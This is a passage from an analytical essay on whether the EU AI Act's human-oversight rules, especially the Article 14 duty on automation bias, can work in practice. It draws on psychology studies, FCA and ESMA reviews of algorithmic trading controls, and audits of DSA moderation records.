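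Laux and Ruschemeier found very little explanation for the clause. The clause was already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021, whose recitals discussed bias only in general terms. The fullest explanation they found is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may come to trust AI "more than their own judgement" and referred to experiments. Recital 73 of the final Act, on human oversight, does not repeat that explanation. The expert group's 2019 checklist had already asked organisations about safeguards against over-reliance on AI, so it is a more likely source than trading law for the concern, though not for the term "automation bias". Nothing in the record explains why the legislators named only this bias.

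### A duty to make people aware

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require providers to reduce that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which the seller of a hiring tool could meet with a sentence in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make it effective. A provider could reply that the same list includes the abilities to "override" and "interrupt", so the legislators could have required more than awareness here. The purpose of the article favours Laux and Ruschemeier, but the wording of the clause gives the provider a reasonable defence.

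Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. Psychologists have linked automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. The seller of a hiring tool can hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV, but only the employer decides whether the recruiter handles 30 applications a day or 300. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes.

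A breach would be hard to prove under either article. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that a person relied too much on the system. An authority could repeat the decisions as an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect evidence to come from experts who examine how the deployer organised its oversight, including the instructions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps might show, for example, that a recruiter accepted 200 scores in ten minutes.

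The authority would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats its hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool selects three women and four men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on such statistics. Where people disagree about the right result, an authority can hardly show that the overseer was wrong to accept the tool's result.

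Because the AI Act names only automation bias, providers may overcorrect. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) could display so many doubts about its system that overseers reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and might also harm an applicant whom the tool had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this risk because they preferred occasional human error to letting machines take over decisions.

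Article 14's clause on automation bias doesn't apply to systems that aren't classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some tools for the uses listed in Annex III from that category, including certain tools that only check an assessment a person has already made. For example, a teacher might mark an essay, see that the software suggests a lower grade, and change the mark without rereading the essay. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and if it does, Article 14 doesn't protect the student. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption.

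### Does awareness work?

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the size of automation bias. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 45%.

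Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. The figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, since few would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. A better tool would mislead radiologists less often, though they might also trust it more.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to review the AI's recommendations properly. Professionals doing realistic versions of their own work showed much weaker bias or none. The radiologists' results are a reason not to rely on that pattern, but the survey suggests that people check more carefully when the result matters to them.

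A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a warning similar to those that Article 14(4)(b) might produce. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Users of the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

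Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and do not conclude that the professionals had automation bias. Discriminatory advice nevertheless skewed the results, so an overseer can reject much of what a system recommends and still pass on its bias.

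The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because no group used the generic AI without one. The researchers also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed, so participants had no financial reason to avoid discrimination. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, calls for such guidance, as well as training and continuous monitoring of results.

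Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which is now old, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

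There is some evidence that training or experience reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task in which both groups had help from an AI. Automation bias, measured by how often people switched to a wrong recommendation, was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. The cadets did not have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. They also differ from the public in ways other than training, and the experiment measured only errors of commission.

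Two experiments on personnel selection directly tested the effect of giving people information. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues found that participants who had read about possible system errors checked applicants' details more thoroughly, but reminding people of their responsibility had no such effect. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues studied how people search through applicants ranked by an AI, and found that explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change the relationship between how people searched and how well they chose. Warnings may therefore make people check more without improving their decisions.

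Task design seems to affect automation bias at least as much as people's knowledge of the bias does. In an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A hiring tool that requires a written justification for every override, but none for accepting a score, would make overriding take more effort than accepting. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that over-reliance falls when people must decide before they see the recommendation.

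Some features meant to help overseers can mislead them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a source they considered supportive, and 34% of the time when it did not. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with such a source and 92% of the time without one. The sources were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Even so, Article 14(4)(c) requires providers to help overseers interpret outputs, and a provider that does so by adding sources may also make overseers easier to mislead.

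A system can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed cases. For a tool that looks for tumours, the additional missed cases could outweigh the benefit.

### What training, authority and support could add

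Defenders of the AI Act can point out that it requires more than awareness. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, each of which can address a cause of automation bias that a warning does not. For example, a deployer could have overseers practise on wrong outputs and give them enough time to read a CV before looking at the score.

The defence is right about what Article 26 allows, but the article lets deployers decide how much training and time to provide. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of instruction, which is probably more than many recruiters will get. Authority also helps little if staff put the company's interests first, as the professionals in the Commission's study did.

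An employer could measure automation bias by mixing invented applications with real ones. Suppose it adds 40 strong applications with deliberately low scores to a month's intake. If recruiters who don't see the scores accept 30 of them and recruiters who do accept only ten, the scores have led recruiters to reject 20 strong applications. The employer should also add strong applications with high scores, to check that recruiters haven't just learned to distrust the tool. The results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, and would give an authority a record of repeated decisions, which a single complaint lacks.

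Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement might be the gold standard, but they expect the EU to be reluctant to require such costly tests. They propose instead that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering every relevant bias. Providers, and ideally deployers too, would then have to keep their measures up to date, perhaps with a checklist verified by psychologists. Laux and Ruschemeier chose the standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended. It was amended in 2026, but Article 14 did not change.

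The draft standard on human oversight already covers testing for automation bias, though mainly for providers. A reference to the state of research would stop providers from relying on warning labels that studies had shown to be ineffective. The reference would be less useful where studies disagree, as they do on time pressure, because providers could choose the ones that suited their product. Requiring providers to test their own interfaces with planted errors would give them less freedom to choose favourable evidence.

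## Paperwork compliance: records of oversight and oversight itself

Paperwork compliance means producing the documents a rule requires without the control they describe. Many of the documents that regulators ask for cannot show whether that control works. A policy under which trained recruiters review every score, for example, reads the same whether the recruiters study each CV or accept 200 scores in ten minutes. By contrast, an employer that plants invented applications among the real ones gets a result that can show the review is failing.

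One can tell paperwork compliance from useful documentation by asking whether the record would look different if the control had failed. A certificate from a course on automation bias would look the same, because the recruiter receives it before overseeing anything. A monthly count of overridden scores would probably look different, because it would fall towards zero if recruiters stopped checking, although it would also fall if the tool improved. The results of a test with planted errors would change most clearly.

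Some documents are useful even though they don't prove that people are in control. Knight Capital's staff would probably have acted sooner if they'd had a written shutdown procedure. But such a procedure doesn't show that anyone can carry it out in time, and a supervisor who accepts it as proof may stop checking whether they can.

### What supervisors found at trading firms

The UK regulator, the FCA, has published two reviews of trading firms' controls. The first, *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), draws on work done before RTS 6 took effect, when the UK was still in the EU. The FCA did not state how many firms it had examined. All of them had controls in the main areas that RTS 6 covers, but some applied one limit to many clients or strategies and set it at a level "often significantly higher than normal trading activity". Such a firm has a maximum order size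 on paper, but the limit would rarely stop an order. Citigroup's hard block of $2 billion for each company's shares was a later example.

The FCA also found many poorly documented decisions, which made it hard for firms to show that their approval process was sound. At some firms, a few people, none of them independent, signed off new algorithms. At most smaller specialist firms, compliance staff took part throughout development but did not always know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms with more complex businesses, compliance staff were not always fully involved.

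The second review, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest annual self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then asked for data and met the firms to discuss particular areas. The self-assessments were better than in 2018, and most firms understood the rules better. But some firms had left out whole elements of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance staff training. Others needed to deal more efficiently with deficiencies they had already identified.

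All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls despite gaps in the documents. The documents alone can't prove that a control is missing or that it works. More worryingly, compliance staff in some firms had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls, so they couldn't be expected to notice a limit that was too loose. The FCA had criticised the same lack of knowledge seven years earlier, but the two samples differ, so they can't show whether the problem has become rarer.

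Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them. RTS 6 makes the buyer fully responsible, but a buyer can keep the vendor's test report on file without being able to judge it.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also used attestations with two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a statement, normally from a senior manager, that the firm has taken the steps the regulator wanted. It is another document, though a false one puts a named person at risk. The FCA had made no further data requests by September 2025, so it had not yet used them to check whether the improvements lasted.

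ESMA (2024) launched the EU's own review of pre-trade controls on 11 January 2024. It was a "common supervisory action", in which national supervisors examine the same subject together, and they carried it out that year. The law firm CMS dates the review to 2022 in its summary of the ESMA briefing, probably confusing it with the May 2022 market crash that prompted it. A Citigroup order had set off that crash. Supervisors had first sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. The 2024 action examined in more depth how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, monitored the controls and outsourced trading to countries outside the EU.

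ESMA announced the results on 2 July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). Most firms had the controls, but some did not run them robustly. Neither the announcement nor ESMA's 2026 briefing gives the number of firms or the share with weak controls, so the finding shows that the problem exists in the EU but not how common it is.

In the briefing, ESMA asks for records that would reveal a failing control. Firms should use quantitative data to justify their limits, test the controls periodically and after incidents, and count how often each one is triggered. If a limit has blocked nothing for a year, it may be far too high, or traders may have made no mistakes, so somebody still has to compare the limit with the size of ordinary orders.

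### What the platforms' records contain

Anyone can compare the DSA's database of statements of reasons with the platforms' own moderation reports, and researchers have done so since the database opened in September 2023.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They paid particular attention to the records of automation, which indicate whether a person took part in a decision.

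Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked no statement as fully automated. X reported that software sometimes acts on posts by itself, yet it marked every statement as manual. Meta may have meant that its employees check the software's accuracy in general, and the Commission's instructions did not define the decision process clearly. Even so, readers learn little from an entry marked "manual" if the platform would have used the same label for a deletion by software.

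None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. Therefore, if a filter failed only in Maltese and kept deleting lawful posts, outsiders could not find the pattern by language.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, the months around the European elections. Every platform filled in the compulsory fields, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never used any of the optional ones. On average, about 41% of a platform's statements gave the vague reason that the content fell outside the scope of the service, compared with 43% when the database opened. More than 12,000 TikTok statements from a single day recorded posts as removed before they were published. These were only about 0.1% of that day's total, but a simple automatic check would have caught the mistake.

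The platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk reports. Tessa and colleagues looked for traces of these measures in the database and found one clear case, a surge in LinkedIn's removals of comments containing election misinformation on 11 September 2024. They could identify it because LinkedIn had used a specific label. The entries for the other surges they examined were too general to show whether the surges were linked to the elections. The platforms may still have acted, since preventive measures need not produce any statements.

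Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common format for their reports, which has made the numbers easier to compare. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for the second half of 2025. The table covers decisions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Decisions in its own report | Decisions in the public database |
|---|---|---|
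| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |

Meta's two sets of figures agree fairly well, but YouTube reported well over a hundred times as many decisions as it sent to the database. Trujillo and colleagues warn that the mismatches can't be explained from the figures alone. The platforms may have made errors, counted differently or read the law differently, and neither record is necessarily right. Researchers also can't see decisions that a platform left out of both records. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore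 proposes checking the public records against the platforms' internal data, which outsiders can't do alone.

### Accuracy figures that a platform cannot miss

The common format also requires figures on how well the software works. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision (the share of the software's removals that were correct) and 52% recall (the share of rule-breaking posts it found).

Accuracy can be much higher than recall, as an invented example shows. Suppose users publish a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. The filter removes 542 posts, 520 of them correctly, so it wrongly removes 22 and misses 480. It has judged about 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%, but caught 52% of those that broke the rules. If the filter broke down and removed nothing, its accuracy would still be about 99.9%, but its recall would fall to zero. Some of the reported figures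 are also hard to interpret, such as YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, identify another gap in the DSA, which makes platforms publish the accuracy they achieved but does not make them declare a target beforehand. A platform can therefore report low accuracy without having missed a declared target. The law also lets platforms calculate accuracy as the share of decisions they did not reverse after complaints, so a platform that rejected more complaints would appear more accurate.

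They propose using complaints differently. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits a mistake, so the number of these reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them. If all those reversals corrected mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals had other causes, such as new evidence from the user.

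The method can prove failure but not success, because many people with a good case don't complain. Agarwal and colleagues also work for Meta and did no tests on real data. This doesn't affect their point about targets, because anyone can check that the DSA's reporting rules impose no such duty.

### The Commission's cases against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026, it made a set of commitments from Meta binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool. Meta has four months to reduce that to two. Even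 before this change, Meta would have passed a check that covered only whether a reporting tool existed.

Three days later, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual risk reports, and the risk had remained largely unchanged. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and to give human reviewers adequate training and resources, among other measures. The finding is provisional and Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

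If the Commission is right, the risk reports did little to protect users, but they helped the Commission argue that Meta knew about the problem and failed to learn from experience. The Commission could make this argument because Article 35 of the DSA requires effective measures as well as a report. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it did not test the rules on human involvement in moderation.

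### What the AI Act's drafters could have known

Almost all of this evidence is newer than Article 14. The FCA's 2018 report was available when the Commission published its draft in April 2021, but it described firms before RTS 6 applied to them. The DSA database opened less than three months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. ESMA's action, the second FCA review and the cases against Meta came later, so they cannot have shaped the article.

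By contrast, the legislators who amended the Act in July 2026 could have read ESMA's results, the FCA's review of the ten firms and several audits of the database, but they left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Under Article 43, providers do this themselves, with no outside examination required, for every use in Annex III except biometrics. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

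A provider of biometric systems may also assess itself if it follows the harmonised standards, and otherwise needs an outside body. Products in Annex I follow the procedure in their own legislation, which for many medical devices includes an outside check. The drafters limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to a recital, professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the different risks of other AI systems. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment later.

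RTS 6 also relies on self-assessment, but firms must repeat it every year and involve their risk and audit functions. The AI Act requires an assessment before the sale and again after a substantial modification, but not by an independent unit. The provider must keep collecting data on the system's performance, but depends partly on deployers for those data. Most deployers, who do the overseeing, don't have to assess their oversight. Some trading firms omitted parts of RTS 6 even under that stricter system. A provider could just as easily leave out of its assessment whether recruiters can find wrongful rejections, and an authority would learn of the omission only by asking for the file.

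The Act improves on the DSA by requiring a target. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a provider declares that its hiring tool sorts 92% of applicants correctly and the employer's own check gives 80%, the tool has fallen short of a published figure. But these thresholds apply to the system, so the provider can meet them without measuring whether recruiters catch any of the 8% that the tool sorts wrongly. Although the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to watch anyone use the tool.

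A seller can write an instruction for use instead of providing a control. A seller that writes "a qualified recruiter must review all results" assigns the work to the employer, who may have 900 applications and one recruiter. The draft standard's conditions on such measures would limit this.

### What the logs show about the overseer

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system's operation. Software writes these logs as the events happen, so they are harder to fill with stock phrases than the statements platforms submit to the DSA database.

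But the Act doesn't require most logs to cover the person overseeing the system. The hiring tool could record every score without recording whether a recruiter opened the CV. Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its logs must identify the people who verified each match. Even then, the log would show the same two names whether the officers had compared the faces or simply pressed a button. An inspector would learn more from how long each officer spent and how often they disagreed with the software.

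Recruiters can game such data. If an employer sets a minimum of two minutes per application, they may leave the CV open while they do something else. Planted errors are harder to game, because a recruiter who doesn't know which applications are invented has to examine all of them properly.

### Impact assessments and standards

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the part of the Act most open to paperwork compliance. A city council, for example, describes its oversight before it starts using a system, when it has no results to report. The Act requires later updates but no yearly review or independent audit. The DSA requires both of very large platforms, yet the Commission accuses Meta of leaving the same risk largely unchanged through four reports. The Commission could ask in its draft template how councils will measure their oversight, which would at least require them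 to name something that can go wrong.

Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies, so the standard's requirements matter a great deal. Companies supply many of the experts on the committees that write these standards, because taking part takes time and money. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in these committees.

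If the final oversight standard requires tests for automation bias on people who resemble the actual users, a provider could fail them. If a description of the training offered is enough, the presumption of conformity would protect providers whose oversight exists mainly on paper.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that better records would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies expect people to do things that experiments show they do badly, such as telling an algorithm's good advice from bad. In his view, requiring oversight then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier escape blame for the harm.

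Suppose a city council uses software to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and the software wrongly flags hundreds of families. Article 14 could then give the council and the supplier an excuse, because the council could say that a trained officer reviewed every flag, as the law requires, and the supplier could point to its declaration of conformity.

The AI Act addresses paperwork compliance in several ways. Oversight is only a backstop for the other requirements, so a supplier can't justify selling a badly tested system by saying that officers will catch its mistakes. Oversight must also be effective, so pointing to an officer who approves everything is a poor defence in court.

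Authorities can also check more than the documents. They can demand the data used to train and test a system and, under stricter conditions, its source code, and they can require the system to be corrected or withdrawn. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a technical test if the documents aren't enough. Providers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches, with a lower limit for small companies.

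These safeguards address Green's criticism better for private companies than for the governments he wrote about. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The council in the example must register its use of the software in an EU database, with a summary of its impact assessment, but it needs nobody's approval. Green would require it to justify using the software, produce evidence that its officers can spot wrongful flags, and submit both to public review beforehand. The justification could become a formality, but the evidence could less easily become one, because an experiment can show that officers miss wrongful flags. The Act doesn't require that evidence from the council, so his criticism holds on this point.

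### Judging the AI Act clause by clause

| Part of the AI Act | Weakness found under the trading or platform rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight, Article 14 | Firms had limits that were too high to stop much | Addressed in the wording, not yet testable in practice |
| Thresholds and declared accuracy, Articles 9 and 15 | Platforms publish accuracy without a target | Addressed for the system, not for its overseers |
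| Automatic logs, Articles 12 and 26 | Platforms' records conflict on whether a person took part | Partly addressed, since most logs need not cover the overseer |
| Instructions for use, Articles 13 and 26 | Some firms knew too little about bought-in algorithms | Partly addressed, since providers must disclose more but deployers need not test it |
| Competent overseers, Article 26 | Some compliance staff could not challenge the traders | Repeated, with less detail than in RTS 6 |
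| Provider's self-assessment, Article 43 | Firms left out parts of RTS 6 | Repeated, without the yearly review |
| Impact assessment, Article 27 | Meta allegedly reported a risk for years without reducing it | Repeated, without the audit |
| Harmonised standard on oversight | No close equivalent | Not yet testable |
| Supervision and fines, Articles 74 and 99 | The first Meta case took more than two and a half years | Not yet testable |

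These assessments of the wording could change once authorities start enforcing the high-risk rules in December 2027. An authority that copied the FCA's method would start with each organisation's assessment of its own controls, but most employers will not have one, so the authority would have to rely on the logs and the provider's technical documentation. Providers must keep that documentation for ten years, but deployers may delete the logs after six months unless another law requires longer retention. An applicant whom the tool rejects in January and who complains in September may find that the description of the oversight still exists but the logs of what happened have been deleted.
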